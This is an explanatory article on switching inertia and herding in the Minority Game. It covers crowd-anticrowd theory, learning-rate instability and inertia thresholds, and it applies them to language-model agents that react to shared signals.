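# Switching Inertia and Herding Among AI Agents That React to Shared Signals

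## What is the Minority Game, and what is switching inertia?

The Minority Game is a repeated game in which many agents choose between two sides, without talking to one another, and those on the less crowded side win. Physicists and economists use it as a simple model of drivers picking a road, traders deciding whether to buy or sell, and routers sending data through a network. All the agents see a shared signal, such as which side won in the last few rounds. If many of them react to it in the same way, they crowd onto one side and lose, and may then all crowd onto the other, which is called herding. Several studies have found that agents herd less when they have switching inertia, meaning that they are slower to change their choices. The questions are why this happens, how much inertia is needed, what its drawbacks are, and whether it would also work for AI agents, many of which run on the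 same few models and read the same reports.

AI agents can herd. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents, all running on one GPT model, choose every day between two identical roads that get slower as more drivers take them. In five runs, nearly all the agents had settled on one road by the time the researchers began showing everyone the previous day's travel times for both. On the first day of these reports, 96 to 100% of the agents chose the road that had been emptier, so it became the congested one. Agents also herded without a shared report. In a run where they knew only their own past travel times, a 29:21 split became 2:48 a day later, because all 29 agents on the slower road switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed.

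### From a bar to a game

The Minority Game comes from a problem about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who each decide independently every week whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up. Each person knows only the attendance in past weeks, uses it to forecast this week's, and goes if the forecast is below 60. But a forecast that everyone shares makes itself wrong, because if all expect few to go, all go. Arthur, in *The El Farol Bar Problem*, likens this to the Liar's Paradox.

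In his simulations, Arthur gave each person several forecasting rules, such as "the same number as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and had them act on whichever had been most accurate. Average attendance settled at 60, although the people attending kept changing. In *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models*, Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues (2013) find this average less remarkable than Arthur did, attributing it to the unbiased mix of rules he happened to use.

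Arthur observes that people keep using a forecasting rule until it has built up a record of failure. He calls this a "built-in hysteresis", and it is close to what later authors call inertia. He also leaves readers to consider what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules. AI agents that share a model may be close to this case.

In 1997 the physicists Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, turned the bar problem into a game that is easier to analyse. In each round, an odd number N of agents each choose side A or side B, and everyone on the smaller side gets a point. Agents learn which side won but not how many agents chose it. The shared signal is the list of winning sides in the last M rounds, so there are 2^M possible signals. A strategy is a table that gives a side for every possible signal. With M = 3, there are 8 signals and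 2^8 = 256 strategies.

Before play starts, every agent draws S strategies at random (two, in most studies) and keeps them throughout the game. After each round, it adds a point to the virtual score of each of its strategies that would have picked the winning side, whether or not it used that strategy. In the next round, it plays its highest-scoring strategy, breaking ties at random. Some versions also subtract a point for a wrong prediction, which doesn't change the ranking.

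A game with five agents and M = 1 shows how this works. The signal is then the side that won the last round, and only four strategies exist: always A, always B, follow (choose the side that won last) and oppose (choose the side that lost last). Suppose the agents hold the pairs of strategies below, and the game starts with an invented signal, A.

| Agent | Strategies | Round 1 (signal A) | Round 2 (signal A) | Round 3 (signal B) |
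|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always A, oppose | A | A | A |
| 2 | follow, always B | A | A | B |
| 3 | always A, always B | B | A | A |
| 4 | follow, oppose | B | A | B |
| 5 | always B, oppose | B | B | B |
| Split A:B | | 2:3 | 4:1 | 2:3 |
| Winning side | | A | B | A |

In round 1 all scores are zero, so agents 1 to 4 toss coins. Agent 5 goes to B because both its strategies give B. Two agents land on A, so A wins, and the strategies always A and follow each earn a point. The signal in round 2 is A again. Agents 1 to 4 each hold one of the two strategies that earned a point, so all four go to A and lose to agent 5. Always B and oppose then earn a point each, which leaves every score at 1. In round 3 the signal is B. Agents 1 and 2 have no choice, since for each of them both strategies give the same side, and the other three toss coins again.

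Agents in this game score the strategies they did not use as if their own move made no difference to the result, an oddity that Kets (2007) discusses in *The minority game*. Agent 3, for example, was on B in round 1 and afterwards credited always A with a win. If it had played A, there would have been three agents on A, and A would have lost.

### Volatility and the crowding ratio

Fewer than half the agents can win any round, and the more lopsided the split, the fewer winners there are. The usual measure of this waste is volatility, σ²/N, where σ² is the average of D² over many rounds and D is the number of agents on side A minus the number on side B. Because the two sides are alike, D averages zero in the long run, so σ² is also the variance of D. In the three rounds above, D was −1, +3 and −1, so σ² is 11/3 and the volatility is about 0.73. Three rounds are too few for a reliable estimate,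 but the one lopsided round contributes 9 of the 11 in the sum of squares.

In the best case, the split is as close to even as an odd number of agents allows, and Moro's *The Minority Game* gives the volatility as 1/N. If all the agents always choose the same side, the volatility is N. The coin-toss benchmark lies between these values. An agent that picks a side at random contributes a variance of 1 to D, so if all N agents do so independently, the variances add up to N and the volatility is exactly 1. A group with a volatility above 1 would do better if its agents ignored the signal and tossed coins.

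Some authors use the number of agents on one side instead of the difference between the two sides. D is twice that number minus N, so their variance is a quarter as large and their coin-toss value is 0.25. A volatility of 0.3 is therefore very good if the coin-toss value is 1, but worse than chance if it is 0.25. Unless otherwise stated, volatility means the version with a coin-toss value of 1.

Results from the two-road experiment can be converted to the same volatility scale. There, an even split gives a travel time of 60 minutes, and coin tossing gives 60.8. By Ezaki and colleagues' formula, each unit of volatility adds 0.8 minutes to the average travel time of 50 drivers, so the 96 minutes that agents averaged without a report correspond to a volatility of about 45, out of a maximum of 50. This conversion measures D from an even split rather than from the crowd's own average. The two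 measures differ little when the crowd swings back and forth (oscillation). When it stays on one side (concentration), variance around its own average would miss the delay, because it is close to zero even though almost everyone is in the jam.

Volatility in the Minority Game depends, to a good approximation, on one number, the crowding ratio alpha, which is the number of possible signals (2^M) divided by the number of agents (N). In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo simulated groups of 11 to 1001 agents with different memories M, and measured volatility from the number of agents on one side. When they plotted volatility against alpha, all their results fell on nearly the same curve. When alpha is low, many agents hold similar strategies.

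When alpha is low, the group does worse than chance because agents with similar strategies crowd onto the same side. Volatility is then roughly proportional to 1/alpha, so with a fixed memory, doubling the number of agents doubles the waste per agent. As alpha rises, volatility falls below 1 and reaches a minimum. At that point the agents divide themselves between the two sides clearly better than they would by tossing coins, even though nobody has told them to cooperate. Volatility then climbs slowly back towards 1, because there are so many signals that the agents can't make much use of them and their choices look random.

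For agents with two strategies, Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *Minority Games*, give an exactly calculated minimum at alpha = 0.3374. Challet and Marsili, in *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game*, found it at about 0.34 in simulations, while Savit and colleagues put it nearer 0.5. Group size probably explains most of the gap, since Chakraborti and colleagues show that the minimum moves to lower alpha as the group grows, and the exact calculation is for an infinitely large group. A group of 101 agents has an alpha of 0.32 with a memory of five rounds and 0.63 with six. Each extra strategy per agent moves the minimum to an alpha about 0.5 higher.

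The minimum also marks the border between two phases. Below it, in what physicists call the symmetric phase, the agents cannot use the signal to predict the winning side, because each side wins half the time whatever the signal is. A history longer than the agents' memory can still be predictive. With 101 agents and a memory of four rounds, Savit and colleagues found that the last four winning sides did not predict the next one, but the last five did. Above the minimum, in the asymmetric phase, some signals favour one side, and part of the population permanently settles on a single strategy. Challet and Marsili call these agents frozen. They found none in the symmetric phase, where every agent keeps using all of its strategies.

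If the model applies to AI agents at all, the symmetric phase matters most for them, because adding more agents that read the same few status messages lowers alpha. However, language models may not behave like holders of random tables. The signal doesn't have to be informative to have its effect. Yeung and Zhang report A. Cavagna's finding that replacing the real history with a random string leaves the variance almost unchanged, provided that all agents receive the same string.

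### Three forms of switching inertia

Agents in the original game have no inertia. Challet and Zhang point out that a player switches as soon as another strategy is one virtual point ahead. Players given more strategies, up to nine each, generally did worse, apparently because they switched more often and got "confused". Challet and Zhang suggested that requiring a larger lead before switching would partly prevent this. They also found that the players who switched most tended to win least, though this is only a correlation, and players may well switch because they are losing. Later researchers have built inertia into the game in three ways.

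The most literal form of switching inertia is a threshold. In *Incorporating Inertia Into Multi-Agent Systems*, Man and Chau model the inertia of people, who may stick to a plan because changing it is costly, they are slow to notice that things have changed, or they hate to accept a loss. Their agent keeps its current strategy until that strategy has fallen further behind the other one than bad luck would easily explain. To decide, the agent takes the gap that has built up between the two virtual scores since it last switched and divides it by the gap that chance alone would typically produce. It switches only when the result passes a cutoff, which is about 1.3 standard deviations at an inertia setting of 0.9. At that setting, if the scores wander like a random walk, an agent that adopted its strategy 50 rounds ago will keep it until the strategy is about 13 points behind.

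*A New Stochastic Strategy for the Minority Game* (Reents, Metzler and Kinzel, 2000) uses a low chance of switching instead, with no virtual scores. An agent that has just won stays on its side, and one that has just lost switches with probability p. With 1001 agents, a nearly even split and p = 0.01, about five agents switch. With p = 1, all the losers join the winners, and in the next round everybody moves to the other side. The GPT agents that went from 29:21 to 2:48 behaved much like agents with p close to 1.

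With a low learning rate, agents still keep virtual scores but respond to them weakly. An agent picks a strategy with probability proportional to e^(ΓU), where U is the strategy's virtual score and Γ is the learning rate. A very large Γ gives back the original game, and Γ = 0 makes all strategies equally likely. If an agent has two strategies and one is a point ahead, it plays the leader 73% of the time at Γ = 1 but only 52% at Γ = 0.1, where the lead has to grow to ten points before the figure reaches 73%. "Inertia" is a slightly odd word for this, because the agent's preference changes slowly but it still switches strategy about every other round while the scores are close.

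A learning rate and a switching chance also add private randomness, meaning chance in each agent's decision that is independent of the chance in any other's. A threshold can work without this randomness. For example, Man and Chau's game with an odd number of agents and two strategies per agent is deterministic once strategies and inertia are assigned. So if agents with a low learning rate herd less, it could be because they are slow or because they no longer move in step. Comparing them with threshold agents is one way to find out which.

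This differs from making every agent wait. If a dashboard refreshes every ten minutes for all agents, each of them reacts less often, but they still react together. Sherrington, in *The Minority Game*, reviews a "batch" version in which all agents update their scores together after many rounds. In the low-alpha phase, if all strategies start with equal scores, the oscillations persist. They shrink when the agents update at random, separate times. But slowness can help a small group. *Minority Games with heterogeneous timescales* reports that, in simulations where slow agents revise together once every several rounds and the rest revise every round, a small slow group profits from the over-reaction of the fast one.

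Old information can also cause instability. In a related model of cooperation, *Beliefs and Cooperation* treats the rate at which agents reconsider and the age of their information as separate quantities. When the information is old and there is little uncertainty in the agents' decisions, the equilibrium becomes unstable and large oscillations can follow. More uncertainty, or more variety among the agents, makes the equilibrium stable again, however long the delay.

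## Why do agents that share a signal over-react?

Fresh and accurate information can cause oscillations too, if everyone uses it to correct the same mistake at once. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) describes how this happens on two roads. When one road is too busy, all its drivers have a strong reason to switch at once, and if there are enough of them, the other road becomes the busy one.

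### Crowds and anticrowds

In the Minority Game, every agent calculates its strategies' virtual scores from the same list of winning sides, so all the agents that hold a given strategy give it the same score. When that strategy does well, many of them switch to it at the same time.

In *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games*, Hart and Johnson call the agents using one strategy a crowd. Each strategy has an opposite, which picks the other side for every signal, and the agents using that opposite are the anticrowd. If the two groups are the same size, they cancel out for every signal, because one goes to A whenever the other goes to B. Only the surplus of one group over the other makes the split uneven. In round 2 of the five-agent game, for example, two agents used the strategy always A, two used follow, and only agent 5 used the opposite of either.

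To add up the surpluses, Hart and Johnson limit the agents to a set of 2^(M+1) strategies, in which any two are either exact opposites or agree on exactly half the signals. This hardly changes the volatility in simulations. If all signals come up equally often, the pairs of opposites push the split around independently of one another, and their variances add up:

σ² = the sum, over all pairs of opposites, of (n − n′)²

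Here n is the number of agents using a strategy, n′ is the number using its opposite, and the squares are averages over time.

A small case shows why a short memory leads to crowding. With M = 2, the set has eight strategies, which form four pairs of opposites. In each pair, one strategy is right whenever the other is wrong, so the top-scoring and lowest-scoring strategies form a pair. Suppose 101 agents each draw two of the eight strategies at random, with repeats allowed, and play the one with the higher score. An agent plays the top-scoring strategy if it drew that strategy at least once, with probability 1 − (7/8)² = 15/64. It plays the lowest-scoring strategy only if it drew that strategy twice, with probability 1/64. The expected numbers of users are as follows.

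| Pair, by rank of score | Users of the better strategy | Users of its opposite | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 8th | 23.7 | 1.6 | 22.1 |
| 2nd and 7th | 20.5 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| 3rd and 6th | 17.4 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| 4th and 5th | 14.2 | 11.0 | 3.2 |

The squares of the surpluses add up to about 837, and dividing by 101 gives a volatility of 8.3. This assumes the draw spreads the strategies evenly among the agents. If a strategy's popularity is unrelated to that of its opposite, the same theory gives half as much, about 4.1. In *Crowd-anticrowd model of the Minority Game*, Hart, Jefferies and colleagues found that simulated runs tend to scatter around these two values. In both cases, the agents do several times worse than if they tossed coins.

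The members of a crowd may keep the same strategy for several rounds, but they move from side to side as a block because the signal changes. Eventually the strategy loses so many points that they gradually switch to another.

With a longer memory, there are more possible strategies, and some agents hold two that both score badly. They have to play one of them, which puts them in the anticrowd, the group playing the opposite of a popular strategy. With 101 agents and M = 5, the opposite of the most popular strategy is often popular too, so the two groups' actions mostly cancel and volatility is low. Giving each agent more strategies weakens this effect because fewer agents have only bad ones. With a very long memory, hardly any two agents use the same strategy or opposite ones, so volatility returns to what it would be if each agent chose by coin toss.

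Hart and colleagues checked the theory by counting the users of every strategy in simulations and putting the counts into the formula. The result agreed closely with the volatility they measured directly, for all the memory lengths they tried. The theory is weaker at predicting the counts themselves, because Hart and Johnson have no exact expression for how popular a strategy's opposite will be. They take this from simulations or approximate it.

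In this theory, variety in agents' strategies keeps volatility down. In the extreme case where all N agents use the same strategy, there is no anticrowd and volatility reaches its maximum of N. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) applies the point about variety to language-model agents competing for a limited resource.

### How a correction becomes an overshoot

In *Trading behavior and excess volatility in toy markets*, Marsili and Challet accept that the crowd-anticrowd formulas fit the simulations when alpha is low, but object that the approach is static because it adds up crowds without following how one round leads to the next. To study these dynamics, they simplify the game until a single equation describes it.

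In the simplest model, agents choose directly between the two sides, without looking up a list of past winners. After each round, every agent lowers its score for side A by D/N and raises its score for side B by the same amount. For example, if 60% of the agents were on A, D/N is 0.2. Each agent then picks a side using the learning-rate rule, with learning rate Γ.

Let y be Γ times half the gap between the scores for A and B. The probability of choosing A is then (1 + tanh y)/2, where tanh is a function that stays close to y when y is small and levels off at 1 and −1. If the agents all start with equal scores, they always have the same y, because they all see the same results. In a large group the split will be close to its expected value, so D is about N tanh y. Each round changes y by −Γ times D/N, which gives

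y(t+1) = y(t) − Γ tanh y(t)

The agents are balanced when y = 0. Near that point tanh y is almost equal to y, so the equation becomes y(t+1) ≈ (1 − Γ) y(t). A small deviation dies out only if 1 − Γ is between −1 and 1, so Γ must be below 2. If Γ is less than 1, the population returns to balance without crossing it. If Γ is between 1 and 2, it overshoots, but by less each time. If Γ is above 2, each overshoot near balance is larger than the last.

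The table applies the equation to 1,000 agents that start with y = 0.1, a split of about 550:450. It shows the expected number on side A and leaves out chance variation, which is typically about 16 agents either way.

| Round | Γ = 0.5 | Γ = 1.8 | Γ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 550 | 550 |
| 2 | 525 | 460 | 426 |
| 3 | 513 | 532 | 609 |
| 4 | 506 | 475 | 344 |
| 5 | 503 | 520 | 714 |
| 6 | 502 | 484 | 227 |
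| 7 | 501 | 513 | 818 |
| 8 | 500 | 490 | 157 |

With Γ = 1.8, the deviation changes sign and shrinks by a fifth every round, because each round multiplies it by 1 − Γ = −0.8. With Γ = 2.5, it also changes sign but at first grows by half each round. The growth stops because tanh levels off, and y settles into a two-round cycle, alternating between a positive value and its negative. Setting y(t+1) = −y(t) gives 2y = Γ tanh y, whose solution for Γ = 2.5 is y ≈ 0.89. Then tanh y is about 0.71, so about 86% of the agents are on one side in one round and on the other side in the next.

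For 1,000 agents, D then has a magnitude of about 710 and the volatility is about 505, compared with 1 for coin tosses. (Marsili and Challet print the variance as N²y², which would give a volatility of about 790, but this is too high because D is N tanh y.) The volatility in the cycle is proportional to the number of agents, so with 2,000 it would be about 1,010.

Each agent in this cycle still makes its own random choice, and about 14% end up on the quiet side. In a large group these independent choices average out, but the bias that all the agents share swings back and forth. To prevent the cycle, the bias has to move less after each result, and lowering Γ reduces that movement.

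The value of 2 applies to scores that move by D/N, which is at most 1 per round, so it doesn't directly apply to a game in which scores move by whole points.

### More drivers, same learning rate

In Chotibut and colleagues' model, drivers choose between two roads, and the cost of each road is proportional to its traffic. The drivers form a continuous flow and use multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule that multiplies the probability of each option by (1 − ε) to the power of its cost, where ε is the learning rate. When the roads are identical, the flow converges to an even split as long as a parameter a is at most 8. This limit matches Marsili and Challet's, because writing the share of drivers on the first road as (1 + tanh y)/2 turns the equation for identical roads into theirs, with Γ = a/4.

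But a is also proportional to the total traffic, because drivers react to a road's cost rather than its share of the traffic. If the cost of each road is half its flow, the system is stable only up to a learning rate of about 0.008 for a total flow of 1,000, and about 0.0008 for a flow of 10,000. Chotibut and colleagues conclude that for any fixed learning rate, however small, enough traffic will make the system unstable. Learning rates that shrink over time don't solve the problem if the traffic keeps growing.

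Above the limit, traffic on identical roads repeats every two rounds, as in the table. As traffic grows, nearly everyone takes the same road in any given round, and the average cost approaches twice the optimum. If one road is better than the other, the cycle becomes more complicated as traffic rises and eventually turns into chaos, in which the flow never settles into a regular pattern.

In all these cases, the average flow on each road over time equals the equilibrium flow. A planner who looked only at long-run averages would think the roads were balanced, even if almost all the drivers were in a jam every day.

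### The critical learning rate with shared information

The full Minority Game has many possible signals, and agents choose between strategies instead of sides. To find out when the agents overshoot in this game, Marsili and Challet follow one signal from each appearance to the next. Between appearances, the agents see the other signals and adjust their scores. A small deviation from the steady state can then come back reversed and larger, as in the simple model. Each of the 2^M signals has to appear twice to complete the pattern, so the full cycle takes 2^(M+1) rounds. A high enough switching threshold can break up this cycle.

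For agents with two strategies each, they obtain a critical learning rate of

Γc = 4 / [(1 − Q)(1 + √alpha)²]

Q measures how settled the agents are. It is the average, over all agents, of the squared difference between the probabilities that an agent plays each of its two strategies. Q is 0 if all agents use both strategies equally, and 1 if every agent sticks to a single one. An agent that plays one strategy 80% of the time contributes 0.36. Settled agents don't react to new results, so a higher Q allows faster learning.

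As alpha approaches 0, the critical rate approaches 4. This is twice the value in the simple model because, with only one signal, half the agents draw two strategies that give the same side, so they cannot react. As alpha approaches 0.34, the critical rate rises to about 7.03, which corresponds to a Q of about 0.77. Between these limits, the rate dips below both values. At alpha = 0.1, Q is about 0.11 and the formula gives roughly 2.6. Above 0.34 there is no critical rate because the game has only one steady state, whereas at lower alpha it has many and the population can jump between them.

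Marsili and Challet later point out in *Continuum time limit and stationary states of the Minority Game* that this formula leaves out the random part of the agents' behaviour and doesn't explain what happens above the critical rate. It also marks a gradual change rather than a sharp boundary. Still, in their simulations of 160 to 640 agents at alpha = 0.1, it gave a useful estimate of where volatility began to rise sharply.

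That analysis also shows that slower learning helps even below the critical rate. When alpha is below 0.34 and learning is very slow, the volatility is (1 − Q)/2. At alpha = 0.1 this is about 0.44, which is clearly better than tossing coins, and it increases as the agents learn faster. Above 0.34 the learning rate doesn't affect the volatility, except perhaps very weakly if the scores move by whole points. *A thermal model for adaptive competition in a market* introduced random choice between strategies into the game, and its simulations fit this pattern. The randomness lowered volatility only when alpha was below the value where volatility is lowest.

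The figures for Q assume that agents start with no preference between their strategies. If they start with strong preferences, they switch strategies less often, so Q is higher, volatility is lower and the critical learning rate is higher. But Marsili and Challet found that this effect disappears when the learning rate is far above critical, because the scores then swing by much more than the size of the initial preferences.

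### Agents that ignore their own effect

Marsili and Challet identify over-reaction as one of two causes of excess volatility. The other, which affects slow learners as well as fast ones, is that agents ignore their own effect on the result, as agent 3 did in the five-agent game.

If 1,000 agents are split 500:500, an agent on side A sees that D is zero and concludes the two sides are equally good. But if it moved to side B, it would be one of 501 agents there and would lose. Its scores don't reflect this reason to stay, so it may well keep tossing a coin. If all the agents do this, the volatility is 1.

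To correct the mistake, Marsili and Challet let each agent subtract some of its own contribution from D before it updates its scores. The weight η on this correction ranges from 0, which gives the original game, to 1, which removes the agent's contribution completely. In the model without shared information, any η above 0 makes slow learners stop choosing sides at random. Each agent settles permanently on one side, and the two groups are as equal in size as possible. The variance σ² falls from N to 0 if the number of agents is even, and to at most 1 if it is odd.

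The effect is just as strong with shared information. Marsili and Challet simulated 101 agents that always played their higher-scoring strategy, and so learned as fast as possible. With eight possible signals (an alpha of about 0.08), volatility fell by a factor of more than 100 as soon as η rose above 0. With 64 signals (an alpha of about 0.63), it fell only gradually.

This small correction matters even though one agent among N has almost no influence on the result. Marsili, Challet and Zecchina show in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem* that if alpha is below 0.34, the slightest allowance for one's own effect reduces volatility by a definite amount, even with infinitely many agents. This is probably because neither side has any advantage on average in this phase, whatever the signal. An agent's strategies are then so evenly matched that even a tiny correction decides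 between them.

Agents don't need to work out what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In the version that Marsili and colleagues solve, each agent adds a small bonus, η, to the score of the strategy it has just used. They describe this as a tendency to stick to the current strategy, so it is closely related to switching inertia. Besides slowing the agents down, the bonus builds up every time an agent uses the same strategy, until the agents are committed to different strategies and no longer move together. An agent's own winnings also increase as its η goes from 0 to 1.

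## Does a higher threshold for switching calm the game?

Man and Chau tested switching inertia directly by making agents wait for stronger evidence before changing strategy. In their simulations, herding at low alpha fell sharply once inertia passed a critical level. But they also changed a second rule, which could explain part of the improvement.

### A test before every switch

Each agent in their game has two strategies, which gain a point for a correct prediction and lose a point for a wrong one. The agent tests whether the one it is using is still the better one. If G is the virtual score of the current strategy minus that of the other, the agent keeps its strategy as long as

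G/δ > x

Here δ is the agent's estimate of how far G would typically move by chance. The cutoff x is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability I, where I is the agent's inertia and is at least 0.5 and below 1. The cutoff is 0 at I = 0.5, −0.25 at I = 0.6 and −1.28 at I = 0.9. When an agent switches, it resets both scores to zero and starts counting rounds again.

An agent with I = 0.5 is close to a standard agent, except that it clears its scores after a switch and keeps its current strategy when the scores are tied. A standard agent breaks ties by tossing a coin.

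Man and Chau estimate δ in two ways. The first treats G as a random walk. In any round, the agent's two strategies make the same prediction with probability 1/2, which leaves G unchanged. Otherwise G rises or falls by 2, with probability 1/4 each. The variance of each step is therefore 2, and after τ rounds δ is √(2τ). The second estimate is the standard deviation of G's actual values since the agent adopted its strategy, which they consider more realistic for a market.

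The table uses the random-walk estimate to show how many points behind a strategy must be before an agent drops it. G can only be even.

| Rounds since last switch | I = 0.53 | I = 0.6 | I = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 64 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 12 | 58 |

The deficit an agent tolerates grows with the square root of time. If one strategy really is worse, its deficit grows in proportion to time, so the agent will eventually drop it. For example, if a strategy falls 0.2 points further behind the other each round and chance plays no part, an agent with I = 0.9 drops it after about 80 rounds.

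### The cycle that inertia has to break

In the standard game, which has no switching threshold, the winning sides at low alpha tend to repeat in a cycle of 2^(M+1) rounds. Ho, Man and colleagues explain this cycle in *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*. Suppose all scores are level when a signal first appears. The agents split roughly evenly, and one side, say B, wins by chance. Every strategy that picks B for this signal gains a point, and every strategy that picks A loses one. When the signal next appears, many agents use a strategy that picks B, so B is crowded and A wins. A's win reverses the score changes from the first appearance.

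The same happens with every signal. By the end of the cycle, each signal has usually led to one win for A and one for B, so all the scores are level again and the cycle can restart.

Wong, Lim and Gao work out the cycles for short memories in *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems*. With M = 1, the cycle lasts four rounds. The table shows the scores of the four strategies from the five-agent game after each round.

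| Round | Signal | Winner | Always A | Always B | Follow | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | B | B | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | B | A | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | A | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In rounds 1 and 2, the scores favour neither side, and the agents split about evenly. Before round 4, the two strategies that pick B for signal A are both two points ahead of the two that pick A, so every agent who holds one of each kind picks B.

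With two strategies per agent, about half the agents have this choice for any given signal. Another quarter hold two strategies that pick A, and the last quarter hold two that pick B. If everyone with a choice goes to the same side, the split is 3:1, or about 376:125 among 501 agents. This agrees with the peak difference of N/2 that *Mesoscopic approach to minority games in herd regime* (2011) derives.

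With a longer memory, the swings are usually smaller in the middle of the cycle, because the scores also reflect other signals that have appeared only once so far. *Maximise Global Gain in the Minority Game* (Liaw, 2008) simulated 10,001 agents with M = 8 and found the largest splits at the beginning and end of each 512-round cycle.

The long cycle explains only part of the waste. Ho and colleagues compared the standard game with one in which the signal is a random string. With up to 3,232 agents and alpha below about 0.2, they found that real histories gave higher volatility than random ones, and that the gap widened as the number of agents grew. A. Cavagna had earlier found that this replacement hardly matters, but in simulations of 101 agents. The game with random signals has no cycle of 2^(M+1) rounds, but the winning side still tended to alternate from one appearance of a signal to the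 next, and volatility was still high. So to calm the game, inertia has to weaken this alternation as well as break the long cycle.

### How much inertia is enough?

Man and Chau calculate the critical level from the first step of the cycle. When scores are level and a strategy wins, it moves two points ahead of its opposite. An agent that holds both and is using the opposite now has G = −2. The cycle depends on such agents switching at once, and they stay put if −2/δ is greater than x. (Man and Chau print this inequality the wrong way round, but their results follow the correct version.)

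With the random-walk estimate over a full cycle, τ is 2^(M+1), so the critical cutoff is

x_c = −2/√(2 × 2^(M+1))

For M = 5, the cycle lasts 64 rounds and δ is √128, or about 11.3. This gives x_c = −0.177, which a standard normal variable exceeds with probability about 0.57. The same calculation for other values of M gives the following levels.

| Memory M | Cycle (rounds) | δ | x_c | Critical inertia |
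|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.0 | −0.5 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 64 | 11.3 | −0.177 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 512 | 32.0 | −0.0625 | 0.52 |

A shorter memory requires more inertia. G has less time to wander in a short cycle, so a deficit of two points looks more significant.

These levels apply to an agent that has kept its strategy for a whole cycle. An agent that switched recently has a smaller δ and reacts sooner, so it can still react quickly when its inertia is above the critical level. At I = 0.6, for example, it tolerates a two-point deficit only from the 32nd round after a switch. *Playing The Hypothesis Testing Minority Game In The Maximal Reduced Strategy Space* (Chau, Chan and Chow, 2007) considers an agent that switches to the opposite of its old strategy and loses in the next round. The agent is then two points behind and switches straight back unless its inertia is above about 0.92.

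The measured estimate of δ gives a higher critical inertia. G starts and ends the cycle at zero, so it varies less than a free random walk. Man and Chau calculate that δ² is T/12, where T is the length of the cycle. For M = 5, T is 64, so δ is about 2.31, x_c is −0.866 and the critical inertia is about 0.81.

This derivation seems to contain two errors. It uses a variance of 1/4 per round for a walk with one-point steps, when the correct value is 1. It also omits the square of G's average, which Man and Chau's definition of δ² subtracts. Correcting both errors gives a δ² of T/6 and a critical inertia of about 0.73 for M = 5. Man and Chau report that 0.81 is consistent with their simulations, but they checked for the cycle only at inertia levels of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.9, which can't distinguish 0.73 from 0.81. With either value, agents that measure the fluctuation need more inertia than agents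 that assume a random walk.

### What happened in the simulations

Man and Chau simulated 501 agents with two strategies each, and gave all the agents in a run the same inertia. They waited until the variance had practically stopped changing, recorded the next 25,000 rounds, and repeated the procedure 150 times with new starting conditions. They compared the results with the standard game.

At M = 5, which gives an alpha of about 0.06, the results agreed with the predicted level of 0.57. Volatility was high at I = 0.53 but much lower at 0.6 and 0.9. To look for the cycle, Man and Chau measured autocorrelation, which is how closely the number of agents on one side matches its value a given number of rounds earlier. The autocorrelation had a clear peak at 64 rounds in the standard game and at I = 0.53, but not at 0.6 or 0.9. Chau and colleagues report the same contrast between 0.53 and 0.9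 at an alpha about a hundred times lower, 0.00064. However, the benefit of inertia shrank when they drew strategies from a smaller set.

Inertia below the critical level made the cycle more regular. At I = 0.53, the peak in the autocorrelation was much stronger than in the standard game. Man and Chau attribute this to the rule for ties. Standard agents toss a coin whenever the scores tie, which makes each cycle slightly different from the last. Agents with inertia keep their current strategy instead, so they are more likely to repeat what they did before. Man and Chau checked this explanation by removing the coin toss from the standard game, and found an equally strong peak.

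Volatility also fell at high alpha for some levels of inertia, even though the standard game has no cycle there. More agents were frozen, and Man and Chau think this let crowds and anticrowds cancel more fully.

The game took longer to settle when agents had inertia, because each agent took longer to decide. Chau and colleagues expect the settling time to rise with inertia. They describe agents with opposite strategies slowly pairing off, after which most have little reason to switch.

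These pairs can also break up. If some signals favour one side, the strategies that pick that side gain points until agents drop the opposite strategies. Chau and colleagues point out that even without such a bias, an agent's scores may eventually cross its threshold by chance. They still conclude that inertia never raises volatility above its level in the standard game, but they base this on simulations and the crowd-anticrowd theory, not a proof.

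### Sticky agents among standard agents

Man and Chau also mixed the two kinds of agent in a game with 501 agents and M = 5. The "sticky" agents had an inertia of 0.9, and the rest followed the standard rules. Whatever the proportions, the sticky agents won more often than the standard ones and kept their success rate close to 50%. For comparison, Liaw's formula for coin tossing, 0.5 − 0.4/√N, gives 48.2% for a group of this size. At the peak of the standard cycle, when the split is 3:1, only a quarter of the agents win.

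The whole group's success rate rose with the share of sticky agents. The standard agents began to do better only when that share reached about 60%, which is also where the 64-round cycle disappeared. Man and Chau attribute this to the remaining 200 or so standard agents being too few to outweigh the sticky ones. When they repeated the experiment at other levels of inertia, sticky agents had an advantage only above the critical level. Below it, all the agents continued to suffer from crowding.

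An agent can also gain from reacting less even if it has no switching threshold. According to *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, the most successful agents in the herding phase of the standard game are those whose own strategies closely resemble each other. Such an agent acts much the same whichever strategy is ahead, so it rarely joins the herd. These agents follow the ordinary scoring rules and never reset their scores, which suggests that the sticky agents' advantage comes at least partly from their slowness to react.

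### Slowness or diversity?

The group's better performance is harder to explain, because the rules make agents more diverse as well as slower to switch. Unlike standard agents, Man and Chau's agents clear their scores at different times, so two agents with the same strategy soon score it differently. Even if their scores matched, they might act differently, because an agent that has held its strategy for longer tolerates a larger deficit.

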